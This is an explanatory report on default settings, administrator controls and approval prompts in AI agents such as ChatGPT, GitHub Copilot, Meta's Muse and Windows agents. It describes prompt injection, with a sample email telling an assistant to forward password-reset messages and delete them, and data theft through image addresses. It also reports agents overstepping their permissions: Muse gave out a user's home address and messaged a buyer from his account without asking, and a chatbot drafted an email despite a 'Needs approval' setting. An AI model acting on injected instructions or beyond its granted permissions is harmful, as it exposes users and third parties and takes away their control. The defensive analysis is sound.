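# Safety defaults in AI products for workplaces and for people at home

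## What a default setting is and who can change it

A default setting is the setting that applies when nobody has made a choice. All software has defaults, because a program has to do something before anyone opens its settings menu. AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini have many. Some control whether the assistant may search the live web or read the user's email, others whether it must ask before it sends a message, and others whether the company may train later models on the conversation. An organisation that buys an assistant normally has an administrator who sets what its members' accounts may do. Someone who signs up at home gets the company's defaults and a menu for changing some of them.

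### Presets, choices and locks

Double-sided printing is opt-in if an office printer uses one side of the sheet until someone ticks a box, and opt-out if it uses both sides until someone unticks the box. The options are the same either way, so the difference affects only people who press Print without checking the setting, and there are many of them. In *Can Indifference Make the World Greener?*, Egebark and Ekström (2016) switched a university's printers from single-sided to double-sided at random points in time, and paper use fell by 15 percent. They also tried a moral appeal to save paper, which had no effect. The 15 percent drop is an example of what researchers call a default effect, a difference in outcome that comes only from which option is preset.

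The printer could also have no preset and refuse to print until the person picks one side or two. This is called an active choice, and it is rarer than it looks, because something still has to happen to people who never answer. Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, studied a large American financial company that until November 1997 gave new employees 30 days to hand in a form stating whether they wanted to join the retirement savings plan. The form had no preselected answer, but the company had an unannounced rule that anyone who didn't return it stayed out of the plan. Only 5 percent failed to return the form, so the rule affected few people. A similar rule could affect many more in an app, where a user can close the window and carry on.

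Finally, the university could lock the printer on double-sided and remove the box. That would be an enforced setting, which the account holder cannot change. Google's *Set Chrome policies for users or browsers*, a guide for people who manage the Chrome browser at work, uses the homepage to show the difference. An administrator can impose a homepage on everybody or supply one that each person may replace. Either way, employees see the same homepage at first, and they learn which rule applies only when they try to change it.

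Administrators also start with presets. Google says in the same guide that many of them leave the default settings alone and configure only things like startup pages, extensions and themes. So a workplace has two layers of defaults, the ones the software company chose for the administrator and the ones the administrator chose or left in place for the staff. In ChatGPT's larger workplace plans, according to OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT*, the owner of an organisation's account can set most permissions for a group of staff to On, Off or Default, and Default applies the setting for the whole organisation. If an employee finds a feature switched on, the employer may have chosen that setting, or it may be an OpenAI preset that nobody at the firm has examined.

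### Agents and the risk they bring

Defaults matter more in AI products now that many of these products are agents, meaning AI systems that take actions such as browsing, sending messages or buying, as well as answering. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, which can look up flight connections, find the lowest price and make the booking without supervision.

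Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. To be included, a system had to work with little human oversight, pursue a broad goal by breaking it into steps, change things outside the conversation, and cope with vague instructions on unfamiliar tasks. In practice, they looked for systems that could take at least three actions in a row without help and alter files or other data on a computer. Twelve of the 30 were chat applications, five mainly operated a browser or a device, and 13 automated work inside a business.

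Staufer and colleagues also point out that a chatbot often does harm through a person who follows a bad answer, whereas an agent can do harm directly. The chatbot's reader is a last check, whether or not anyone planned it that way. An agent needs a different check, usually an approval prompt, which asks the user to confirm an action before the agent takes it. How often the agent has to ask is a setting. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, an undated help page, lists four levels for apps that an organisation connects to ChatGPT. At the strictest level, ChatGPT asks before it reads anything. The loosest level lets it do everything available to it without asking. OpenAI supports that level only for some individual apps and describes it as carrying elevated risk.

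The best-known danger is prompt injection, the programmer Simon Willison's name for instructions hidden in content an AI reads and meant to make it act against its user. The user's request and the web page or email the agent has fetched reach the model as one run of words, and the model cannot reliably tell which words have authority over it. An attacker who can get text in front of the agent can therefore try giving it orders. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) imagines an email to somebody's assistant claiming that the owner wants all password-reset messages forwarded to a certain address and then deleted from the inbox. People often confuse prompt injection, where the user is the victim, with jailbreaking, where the user tries to trick a model into saying something it should not.

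Theft of this kind requires all three parts of Willison's trifecta: access to private data, exposure to content that strangers can write, and a way to send information out. If any one is missing, the attack mostly fails. An agent that browses the web but holds no private data has little worth stealing. If an agent can read private files but can't send anything out, it may still produce a misleading summary, but the attacker won't receive the files. An email account can supply all three, since it contains private information, anyone can write to it, and it can send messages. Information can also leave in less obvious ways, such as a request to load an image from an attacker's website, with the stolen text included in the image's address.

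Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such attacks by June 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The companies promptly fixed almost all of the flaws, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. Those fixes do little for people who connect tools from several makers, because no single company controls the combination. No complete fix has arrived since. In late 2026, OpenAI still warned in its help page *Lockdown Mode* that this optional setting, which restricts outgoing connections, does not guarantee protection against data theft.

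Settings can turn on or off web access, a connected mailbox and permission to send, so the presets largely determine how many accounts have all three. But an agent that books a flight needs the traveller's details, has to read websites written by strangers, and must send the details to an airline. Booking a flight therefore requires this dangerous combination, and a preset that blocks it protects people partly by preventing the agent from doing what they asked.

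### From free accounts to managed workspaces

The plans on sale do not divide neatly between companies and consumers. ChatGPT's plans range from a free account to a negotiated contract, as OpenAI's *Pricing* page showed in mid-2026 and its *ChatGPT Business* help page showed after the rules changed that August.

| ChatGPT plan | How a customer gets it | Who sets what it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Free | One person signs up | That person |
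| Go, Plus, Pro | One person signs up and pays | That person |
| Business | Someone buys 2 to 200 seats online | Owners and administrators, mostly for all members at once |
| Enterprise | An organisation agrees a contract with OpenAI's sales staff | Owners and administrators, who can give different groups different rules |

The plans in the first two rows are personal accounts, free or paid, that an individual holds under consumer terms. Enterprise is a managed workspace, a group of accounts that an organisation runs and its administrators control. Individuals who pay mostly get more capacity. Plus expands deep research (long searches that end in a report) and agent mode, and Pro raises both to the maximum. The advertised additions include nothing like an administrator's controls. A person living alone may well not want any, but a parent who pays for Pro gets an agent that can do more, without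 any added means of controlling it.

OpenAI's Business plan shares some defaults with its plans for large organisations, but not all. It costs $25 a month for a standard seat, or $20 a month if paid yearly, and can be bought without speaking to a salesperson. By default, OpenAI does not train its models on content from Business or Enterprise workspaces, while it trains on content from free accounts unless the user opts out. Apps start switched on in Business, whereas in Enterprise and Edu, the plan for universities, new apps generally stay off until an administrator reviews them, although a new workspace begins with a selected set already on. The ability to edit Google Docs, Sheets and Slides through the Google Drive app is also on by default in Business and off in Enterprise and Edu.

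Administrators' controls also differ by plan. Enterprise, Edu and the plans for healthcare and teachers include role-based access, which lets an organisation allow an app for its accountants and block it for everyone else. Business does not include it, so the administrator of a 150-person workspace has to allow or block the app for everyone. That administrator also cannot stop members from inviting colleagues while the workspace has free seats. In Business, as on a personal account, each user switches on Lockdown Mode individually, whereas in a managed workspace an administrator assigns it.

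Anthropic similarly gives small organisations the same default as individuals for one setting in its coding agent, Claude Code. In a 2026 note on the page *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison reported that the company had made auto mode, in which the software approves many of its own steps, the default on the Pro and Max plans for individuals and the Team plan for organisations.

One person can also move between several of these levels of control in a single day. Google's Chrome user policies apply on any device where an employee signs in with the managed account, but not when the employee signs in with a personal Gmail address. OpenAI's *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise* explains that owners can block members from staying signed in to a work and a personal account at the same time. At a company's request, OpenAI can also restrict its email domain so that employees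 can't connect their work mailboxes to personal ChatGPT accounts. Employers use these restrictions because the workplace protections apply only to the work account.

### The preset, the control and the loss

Three questions apply to any of these settings: what the preset is, who may change it, and who loses if it is wrong. The questions are easy to confuse, and the person who may change a setting is often not the one who loses if it is wrong.

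Even a product's default setting can be hard to establish. Kochar and colleagues audited 30 AI products from 18 companies in October 2026 using privacy policies, help pages and developer documentation, so their audit covers the controls that companies describe and cannot confirm that those controls work as described. A setting's name may not show how it behaves either. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) describes a test in which a permission in the Claude chatbot was set to "Needs approval", but the chatbot created an email draft without asking. An automatic reviewer had approved the step, and nothing on the screen told the user so. An email draft does little harm, but a user relying on that label would have expected to be asked.

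In the case of the email that asks an assistant to forward password resets, the home user who connected the mailbox is also the one who could have changed the settings, and the stolen accounts are theirs. Nobody else is there to catch the mistake. Other people may be harmed too, because the mailbox holds their messages, even though they are neither users nor customers of the AI product.

In a large organisation, an employee uses the agent, an administrator in another department decides whether it can read email, and any loss falls mainly on the employer and on the customers whose records were in the inbox. This arrangement gives the decision to someone whose job includes thinking about it, and it gives the employer a reason to pay for that job. It also leaves the employee subject to rules made for somebody else's benefit. A small firm may have the same roles without the same separation between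 them. OpenAI makes whoever signs up for ChatGPT Business the workspace's owner, and in a firm of two that owner is probably also a daily user, has no security staff, and bears much of the loss personally.

Economists who study defaults often ask what a benign planner would choose on everyone's behalf, and Carroll and colleagues build their model of retirement saving around such a planner. Nobody who sets defaults in AI products quite fits that role. An administrator works for the employer, and will probably protect employees and customers most carefully where their losses also hurt the firm. An AI company choosing presets for individuals has reasons to protect them, since people abandon products that hurt them, but it also has reasons to want features switched on and data coming in. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that six large American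 developers appeared to train on users' chats by default, and asked whose interests the collection served. Readers can likewise ask whose risk is managed by each preset an agent comes with, and by each lock an administrator puts on one.

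## What workplace administrators can switch off

Suppose an account manager at a company with ChatGPT Enterprise wants the assistant to watch a Gmail inbox and draft a reply whenever a client writes. If ChatGPT may also send the reply, the job has all three parts of Willison's trifecta. An administrator's decision takes effect through four kinds of rule that apply before ChatGPT acts: the organisation's policy, the account manager's role, the Gmail app's settings, and the settings for each action the app can take. A log then records what happened.

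### From the policy to the log

ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer assignments, can run event-triggered tasks, which start by themselves when an email arrives, someone posts in a Slack channel, or a programmer proposes a change to code on GitHub. The feature came out on 25 August 2026 with its permission off, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*, and OpenAI's guide to workspace settings still listed it as off on 1 December. Nobody in the company can set up these tasks until an owner or administrator turns the permission on. If they turn it off again, existing tasks stop processing new events.

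An administrator can grant the permission to one role, such as client-facing staff, and leave it off for everyone else. Under the rules that OpenAI announced on 13 August, a user who holds several roles has a permission if any of them grants it, even if another role sets it to Off. Suppose event-triggered tasks are on for the whole workspace, and the administrator sets them to Off in a role called Finance. An accountant in Finance who also holds an unedited role called Project Leads can still create the tasks, because Project Leads follows the workspace setting. To block the accountant, the administrator has to set both roles to Off. Lockdown Mode works separately from these role rules.

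The account manager also needs the Gmail app, and the organisation chooses which apps its staff can use. In March 2026, OpenAI released new versions of its apps for Box, Notion, Linear and Dropbox. Some could now change files and notes as well as read them, and OpenAI left all four off until an administrator had reviewed what they could do. Since 8 October, administrators have also been able to make plugins available, install them for people or disable them, by role. A plugin bundles apps with instructions for a particular kind of work. Whatever administrators choose, the employee's own rights at Google or Microsoft still apply, so ChatGPT cannot open a shared folder that the account manager could not open.

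Two settings then control what the app may do. The first determines which of the app's functions ChatGPT can use. In Slack, for example, an administrator might let it create a reminder but not upload a file. The second determines when ChatGPT must ask for approval. Since 8 June its preset has been "Important actions", which lets ChatGPT read from connected apps automatically but makes it ask before a step that could have a meaningful effect elsewhere, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. In the account manager's case, ChatGPT would read a stranger's email without asking, and the first approval prompt would probably appear when it was about to send something. That is a sensible place for a check, but the check works only if the system recognises which actions are important.

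Staff can build workspace agents and share them with colleagues, and the builder controls some of the safety settings. In the June 2026 text of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, administrators have separate permissions for running agents, building them, publishing them to colleagues, and publishing them with a connection that belongs to the agent. OpenAI warns about the last of these, because an agent built on somebody's personal login lets everyone who uses it act as that person. By default, an agent asks before every change it makes in a connected app. The builder can change this, and for some apps can select "Never ask", so an employee in marketing could turn off the prompt.

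A builder can also restrict an agent, for instance by allowing it to email only addresses at the company's own domain. These restrictions apply to the agent's requests, not the results. OpenAI gives the example of a rule that stops an agent from searching email for the word "confidential". A search for something else can still return a message that contains that word.

The log comes last because it records actions after they happen. Administrators have been able to see the activity of workspace agents since May 2026, and to review other recorded events in a central console since August. Since September the log has also included changes to the policies for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can help a firm find out who loosened a rule. Employees may not realise how much their employer can see. On 20 October OpenAI began letting members hide chosen conversations behind a four-digit PIN. This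 protects them from a colleague at the same desk, but the organisation's message logs still include them.

### Off at launch, and for how long

Administrators have these controls whether a feature is on or off by default. OpenAI's 2026 release notes show that Enterprise defaults varied by feature and sometimes changed within weeks.

| Feature in ChatGPT Enterprise | At launch or announcement | Afterwards |
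|---|---|---|
| Workspace agents | Off, 22 April | Still off on 7 May |
| Sharing home-made plugins with colleagues in Codex | Off, 21 May | On from 5 June |
| Improved memory, which draws on past chats | Off for about two weeks from 25 June | On unless an administrator opted out |
| ChatGPT Work on web and mobile | Off for two weeks from 9 July | On unless an administrator opted out |
| Publishing ChatGPT-built websites ("Sites") to the public | Off, 9 July | Still off on 15 October |
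| Computer History, which records activity in chosen apps | Off, 13 August | Needs an administrator's permission, then the member's |
| Event-triggered tasks | Off, 25 August | Still off on 1 December |
| ChatGPT inside Microsoft Word | Administrator's choice, 17 September | On from 1 October |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, a model for Work and Codex | Off, 29 September | Needs an administrator |

If an administrator had changed no settings all year, members of the workspace would have ended up able to use Work, improved memory and ChatGPT in Word, but not to publish a website to the public or have an agent react to incoming email. Work and improved memory had a two-week preview period in which an organisation could test the feature, write a policy or refuse the feature before members had it. If the administrator did nothing in those two weeks, members got the feature automatically.

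OpenAI seems to have judged that the features it left off needed a definite yes. One runs without a person starting it, one shows company material to the public, and one records what people do on their computers. But being an agent doesn't by itself keep a feature off, since Work is an agent that operates across connected apps and files. OpenAI may also have a commercial reason for its choices. Use of ChatGPT in Word counts against a customer's paid allowance, so OpenAI gains when that feature starts on.

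The default for plugin sharing reversed in 15 days. On 21 May, Enterprise customers who wanted it had to ask a contact at OpenAI. From 5 June it was on by default for eligible workspaces, and customers who did not want it now had to disable it through a configuration file. Universities on the Edu plan had it on from the beginning.

Approval of one model can also carry over to another. Administrators had to enable GPT-6.1 Sol themselves. But when OpenAI brought GPT-6 to ordinary chats on 7 October, it applied their existing access setting for GPT-6 Sol, with no new preview period. Administrators could still turn GPT-6 off.

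OpenAI sets stricter defaults for customers who handle patient records. On 1 December, it listed improved memory as off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in Enterprise workspaces set up for regulated work, long after the feature had come on for other Enterprise customers. OpenAI's contract for handling patient data does not cover the feature. Both kinds of customer pay for a managed workspace, so the customer's legal duties explain the cautious default better than price does.

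### How Copilot's defaults reversed

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, sells a coding assistant called Copilot. A large customer has an enterprise account with several organisations under it, and administrators at both levels. In November 2025, GitHub corrected a fault in how the two levels worked together. If the enterprise's administrator had never set a policy, it would now be disabled in every organisation except those that already had it on, and an organisation's administrator could not turn it on. Organisations that kept the policy on and later switched it off needed the enterprise's permission to switch it back on.

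Features therefore stayed off if an administrator left the policy unset, though this was not true of every feature. That same month, GitHub (2025) gave administrators a switch for agent mode in the code editor, where Copilot works through a task in several steps. All users already had agent mode, so GitHub set the switch to Enabled by default to avoid disrupting them. On 27 July 2026, GitHub (2026) introduced a separate policy for the Copilot app and set it to "Enabled everywhere", so that developers could start without any action by an administrator.

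GitHub Copilot administrators used to turn on each new model by hand. Under the policy announced in *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise*, any model that reached general release would be on unless the customer opted out. Administrators had 28 days to change the policy before it affected their users. GitHub then began applying it on 26 August and finished the rollout by 1 September, according to *Global model policy generally available*. If an administrator had explicitly enabled or disabled a model, that choice stood. Models that nobody had configured were set to "Delegate to default policy", so they change whenever an administrator changes the policy.

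GitHub left two groups of models off by default: open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, such as DeepSeek and Kimi K2, and models that require data retention, meaning that somebody keeps a copy of what users send. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is in the second group. GitHub (2026) made it available in November to individuals on the Pro+ and Max plans and to companies on Business and Enterprise, but company administrators had to turn it on first. GitHub mentioned no such step for individuals, although the model and its retention requirement were the same.

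The next extension went beyond models. Digital Matters' *GitHub Copilot Default Enablement* (2026) reports that GitHub announced the change on 24 September. From 22 October, features that administrators had left unconfigured would follow a new overall policy, which would start as Enabled. The change covered Copilot's automatic code review and its connections to outside tools through MCP, a common standard for linking AI models to other software. Features in preview stayed off until someone opted in, as did the option to store a programmer's local sessions in the cloud, which GitHub excluded from the change.

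In *GitHub Copilot Defaults Flip Oct 22*, Convective, a consultancy that sets up AI tools for companies, advised readers six days before the change never to leave the MCP setting to a default. Convective sells that kind of help, but its reason was good, because MCP lets Copilot reach tools and data outside the code. In Willison's terms, each connection may bring in text that strangers wrote or let private files out. GitHub's exceptions mostly concern who supplies a model and who keeps the customer's data, so they help a company worried about prompt injection less than one worried about its data contracts.

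There is a fair case for GitHub's reversal. If an administrator must approve every new model, a firm whose administrator is busy may leave its programmers on old models for months without anyone deciding to. The administrator can also restore the earlier rule with one switch. But Enabled applies to future features as well as current ones, so someone who accepts it in October also accepts whatever GitHub releases next spring. In *About default availability of Copilot models*, GitHub recommends that administrators keep up with new models and choose a setting for each. Companies that have someone with time to do this are the ones that least need a default.

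If an administrator chooses "Let organizations decide", any setting that an organisation has not configured follows the organisation-level default, according to Convective. GitHub (2026) said in August that it would put its cloud-based agent, Copilot's chat on the GitHub website and its chat in the phone app under a single policy. An administrator who wants staff to ask Copilot questions but not delegate whole tasks to it may find that one switch covers both.

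In August GitHub was also considering whether to abolish the linked state and require an explicit decision on the model policy. That would be an active choice, and as with the retirement form, the rule for people who never answered would matter more if there were many of them.

The number of administrators who leave policies unconfigured is hard to establish. GitHub could presumably work it out, because before the October change it showed each administrator a banner with the number of policies they had left unconfigured. Its July and August notices about the model policy gave no total. Google has said that many Chrome administrators leave the presets alone, which suggests that the number is large, but it was describing a browser and gave no figure. Without a total from GitHub, nobody outside the company can tell whether the reversal affected a few neglected accounts or most of its customers.

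### What smaller organisations get

Several of the ChatGPT controls described above come only with the larger plans. OpenAI announced role-based plugin access for Enterprise and Edu, and group managers, who can handle permissions for their own team, for Enterprise. Detailed rules on which websites an agent may visit from an employee's computer, and whether it may upload or download files there, are also limited to the larger plans. The Business plan lacks these controls as well as role-based access to apps.

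Business customers also seem to have had less warning about ChatGPT Work. In July 2026, OpenAI described the two-week preview only for Enterprise and Edu. Business workspaces were to get Work on the web and on phones within days, along with individual Plus users, while Free and Go accounts did not get it there. It is less clear whether workspace agents are off by default for Business customers. In April, OpenAI announced that they would be off by default for both Business and Enterprise, but by June it confirmed this only for Enterprise on its help page. Business administrators can at least control who uses the agents and see what the agents have done.

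GitHub gave Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise customers the same 28 days' notice, the same policies and the same preset, so a software firm with ten programmers can refuse new features just as a bank can. But the smaller firm is less likely to employ someone whose job is to watch for them, and a longer notice period would not help much if nobody reads the notice.

Since 6 August, administrators on the Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare plans have been able to stop the ChatGPT desktop app from updating itself, so that they can test each version before staff receive it. OpenAI leaves automatic updates on by default. An organisation that turns them off has to install security fixes itself, and OpenAI does not offer extended support for old versions. A bank with a team for this may benefit from the delay, but a firm of twelve would probably end up running an old version with known flaws. Small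 firms may therefore be better off without this control, which the Business plan lacks.

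## What a personal account allows and when it asks

Someone who signs up for an AI agent at home has no administrator to test new features or decide which apps are safe. The company does some of this through its presets, which determine what the agent can do on the first day. After that, the user makes particular decisions through approval prompts.

### What an agent can do on the first day

A new ChatGPT account can search the live web, show images from websites and download files to analyse. It can also run deep research and agent mode, within the plan's limits. OpenAI lists all of these among the features Lockdown Mode removes, so an account keeps them until its owner turns that mode on. By default, programs that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its panel for drafting documents and code, can use the network only after the user approves.

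Meta built Muse to take more initiative. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent with its own browser on a computer in Meta's cloud, where it fills out forms, negotiates prices and keeps working after the user has closed the app. It also makes unrequested suggestions, such as a menu for a dinner party. Most uses are free, and the service is for people aged 18 and over, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). Users choose which apps Muse connects to and can let it read their email without letting it send any.

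On Android phones, Muse may have started with wider access than that. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes internal posts by Meta employees. Muse had reminded one of them to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, although she was sure she had not given it access to other apps. A colleague replied that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android. Signal's encryption protects a message in transit, but a notification can display the text on the phone, where an app with that permission can read it. If the colleague was right, Muse could see part of what many apps received even if the user had declined to connect any of them. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users* mentions a technology columnist who similarly complained that Muse had read his messages without explicit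 permission.

Constantin (2026) reports in *'An extreme privacy violation'* that Meta called the cases Reuters described isolated incidents. A stricter preset would not have prevented all of them. One employee's regular fishing weather update included two bank balances, though he had never discussed banking with Muse, and he feared they were somebody else's. Muse had also given staff made-up information about purchases, so it may have invented the balances too. Neither explanation involves a setting he could have changed. More than ten million people had downloaded the app by then. Within a week, Montana's attorney general was leading an investigation by several states, according to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026).

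A user can change a preset later, but the change does not undo what the agent has already read. In Sataua (2026), *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*, Ebrahim Bagheri, who studies information at the University of Toronto, gives the example of an agent with access to a credit card. The agent takes in the whole transaction history within seconds, and cancelling its access does not take that history back. OpenAI's always-on dots have the same limit. Users can stop them from sharing memory with ChatGPT, but information the agent has already received stays until the user asks OpenAI to delete it.

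| Product | Date of the description | Works from the start | Needs somebody's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal account | Late 2026 | Live web, images from websites, file downloads, and deep research and agent mode as the plan allows | Network access for programs in Canvas |
| Muse | September 2026 | Its own browser, unrequested suggestions, work in the background | Connecting an app, sending an email, buying something |
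| Claude Code on the Pro and Max plans | 2026 | Auto mode, in which the software approves many of its own steps | Fewer steps than without auto mode |
| Windows agent workspace (a test version) | 5 December 2025 | Nothing | An administrator's switch, then access to personal folders |

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI released Lockdown Mode on 13 February 2026 for its Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) promised a consumer version within months, and on 4 June the company began offering the mode to personal accounts and the Business plan. An individual turns it on under Settings, then Security, and confirms.

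Lockdown Mode interrupts the last step of a prompt injection attack. Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions telling ChatGPT to find the user's insurance number and add it to the end of a web address. Normally, if ChatGPT opened that address, the request would send the number to whoever runs the site. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can open only stored copies of web pages, so the request never leaves the network OpenAI controls. Hidden instructions can still reach the model through a stored page or an uploaded file, and they can still distort an answer.

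OpenAI closes the other routes out in the same way:

- ChatGPT does not fetch images from the web and may not display images in ordinary answers.
- Deep research and agent mode stop working.
- Programs in Canvas cannot use the network, even with the user's approval.
- ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis, although the user can still upload them.
- On personal and Business accounts, connected apps lose live access and the ability to make changes wherever these conflict with the mode's protections. The Finances feature and the shopping agents stop working altogether.

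OpenAI describes these restrictions as deterministic, meaning they hold whatever the model does. Training a model to ignore hidden instructions makes each attempted theft less likely to succeed, but a blocked connection works even when that training fails. Blocking the connection also stops the user's own requests, so people who turn on Lockdown Mode lose legitimate uses too.

Lockdown Mode does not change memory, the sharing of conversations or OpenAI's permission to train models on them. A user who wants to stop the training has to go to a separate menu. Despite its name, the mode also leaves network access in Codex unchanged, so a programmer who has already let Codex use the internet still has an agent that can send data out.

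A user can also turn off the mode for one chat by clicking a label next to the message box, so somebody can leave it on for months and turn it off only to ask about train times. But memory keeps working in the unlocked chat, so ChatGPT could bring private details from earlier conversations into the one chat that has live access to the web. A careful user would want to turn off memory as well.

Lockdown Mode is stricter in one respect on a personal account than in a large organisation's managed workspace, because it blocks apps' risky actions itself. In a managed workspace, administrators decide which apps people in Lockdown Mode can use. The choice is theirs, but OpenAI recommends against allowing apps they do not trust, and against letting even a trusted app make changes if an attacker might be able to see the result. An administrator who ignores this advice can leave a route open to attackers.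 A home user cannot make that mistake, but also cannot make an exception for an app they need, such as a shared family calendar that ChatGPT updates.

OpenAI said in February that most users do not need Lockdown Mode, which it intended for a small group facing advanced threats, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. Its help page still says the mode is not for everyone, and describes the intended users as people and organisations that handle sensitive data and want stricter protection. The mode disables agent mode and deep research, which are much of what Plus and Pro subscribers pay for. That is a good reason to leave it off by default, and many people would turn it off in the first week if it started on.

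The argument about who faces threats is weaker. An attacker who wants a particular executive's files will aim at that executive, but someone who wants any working password-reset link can send the same hidden text to thousands of mailboxes. A retired teacher who has connected her inbox to ChatGPT is as good a target for this as anyone. How much she needs Lockdown Mode depends on how often these attacks get past ChatGPT's ordinary protections, and OpenAI did not give that rate in its announcement.

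OpenAI introduced the Elevated Risk label on the same day. It marks a short list of features in ChatGPT, Codex and the Atlas browser that carry network risks OpenAI believes the industry has not yet fully solved. When a developer goes to give Codex internet access, the settings screen shows the label and explains what will change, what could go wrong and when the access makes sense. The developer can also limit Codex to a list of approved websites. OpenAI intends to remove the label from a feature once its safeguards are good enough. People who already have a feature turned on may not see a warning in the settings menu, since they have little reason to open it.

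### One switch for everyone on a Windows PC

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), last updated on 5 December 2025, describes a Windows setting that lets an agent work in the background while the computer's owner does something else. The first agent to use it, Copilot Actions, clicks, types and scrolls through programs as a person would. During testing, the setting was off by default and available only to volunteers who test early versions of Windows.

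Lockdown Mode is also off by default, but with the opposite effect. It removes abilities from ChatGPT, so someone who leaves it off has the more capable and more exposed agent, whereas someone who leaves the Windows setting off gets no agent workspace. Comparing two products' defaults therefore requires knowing what each setting does as well as whether it is off.

When somebody turns on the Windows setting, the system creates a separate account and desktop for each agent. Microsoft calls this a security feature because it keeps the agent apart from the person's session and lets Windows record which of them did what. The agent can use any program available to all the computer's users. In the first test version, agents could also read and change files in six personal folders, including Documents and Pictures, and the only way to prevent this was to turn the setting off. By the December update,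 Windows asked for consent by default before giving an agent access to those folders. For each agent, the user could choose to always allow access, decide each time or refuse.

Only an administrator can turn the setting on, and it then applies to every user, including other administrators. On a home PC, the administrator is generally whoever set it up. If a mother turns the setting on so that Copilot can sort her photographs, she also makes agents available on her son's account and her own mother's. Each of them still has to answer requests for access to folders, and they may not have read Microsoft's warning that malicious text in a document can override an agent's instructions and lead it to leak data or install harmful software.

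An administrator can switch agents on, but under Microsoft's principles for Windows agents, they should have no special access to an agent that acts for somebody else. This protects a wife whose husband controls the family computer, but it also means that the mother can introduce an agent to her son's account without being able to manage what it does there. A company administrator who did the same for an employee could rely on a written policy, role permissions and a log.

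The feature was still a test version in December 2025, and Microsoft planned to add more detailed controls before its general release. A cautious default has little downside for a company at that stage, when nearly everyone with access has volunteered to try the feature.

### The keyboard sale

Meta's announcement of Muse in the United States is dated 8 September 2026, and Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) covered it that day. Muse had been out for almost three weeks by 28 September, though Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, put the launch only "a few days" before that date. Meta had planned to release it in April but delayed it to make it more secure. Vishal Shah, a Meta vice president, told Katie Paul of Reuters that the extra work had brought it up to the minimum standard for public use, and that nobody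 could promise it would never make a mistake.

Late that month Matt Robb, a Toronto man who reviews consumer technology online, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* that Muse accepted a low offer on a computer keyboard and gave the buyer Robb's home address. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 p.m. and sent several messages. At 9:27 Robb's account automatically replied "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was not available. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then sent an apology from Robb's account, offered to arrange another day, and told Robb what had happened. These details come from Muse's summary, which Robb posted as a screenshot.

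David Singleton, who works on Muse, replied publicly that he had contacted Robb to investigate. He added that when Meta had looked into similar reports with users, it consistently found that Muse had followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission. Robb disputed that this described his case, saying Muse asked him nothing about the sale until the buyer was already there.

Sood points out that Singleton's statement concerned earlier complaints, so it does not establish what happened to Robb. Sood also notes that Robb's screenshots do not show which permissions he had given. Both men could be right. Robb had agreed to let Muse run his listings, and the agent may have asked properly once and then treated his approval as covering every later message to buyers. In that case, the sale went wrong because one approval was too broad. If Robb had given no such permission, Muse skipped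 a check that Meta had promised. According to Sataua, Robb has talked with Meta about what went wrong and has made peace with the buyer.

Robb made the clearest change when he told Muse never to agree to a pickup without checking with him. Meta brought Muse to the European Union on 7 December, as its *Meet Muse* (2026) announced, on much the same main terms as the American launch. GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU* (2026) reports that Muse is open to adults, that users choose which accounts it may read, and that it asks before important actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. The examples don't include giving out an address or agreeing to meet someone, though a user might reasonably consider both important. Training on users' conversations is on by default, and users can turn it off.

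### Approval prompts in place of an administrator

A company administrator can ban agents from sending email, and the rule still holds months later when an employee is in a hurry. With an approval prompt, the user decides just before the agent acts. The user knows things an administrator cannot, such as whether a buyer seems trustworthy or a price is fair, but has to make the judgement every time, often on a phone while doing something else.

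The prompts mostly cover actions that affect the outside world. Muse asks before it sends an email or spends money. Canvas asks before a program uses the network, and Windows asks before an agent opens personal folders or runs a connector to another app. But once the user has connected an account, an agent can usually read from it without asking again, as ChatGPT can at work under the "Important actions" preset. A stranger's hidden instructions will therefore normally reach the agent before the user sees any prompt.

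The part of the system that asks for permission also matters. If the agent wrote the request, an attacker who controlled it could make it describe a theft as a routine backup. Meta avoids this by running a second agent, called Sentinel, on the same computer as Muse but separate from it. Nothing Muse does reaches the internet until Sentinel approves it. GeekRadar explains that when an action needs the user's permission, Muse pauses and the app shows the request directly, with details such as an email's recipient. The user can then check the recipient without having to trust Muse's description.

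Such a check compares the action with the permissions the user has given, which are usually broad and may cover a whole task or last for an agreed period. "Reply to buyers about the keyboard" is a reasonable permission, but it also covers a reply that contains a home address. To catch that reply, Sentinel would have to judge the content of the message as well as its type. People who build workplace agents in ChatGPT have a similar problem, because their restrictions apply to an agent's requests and not to the results.

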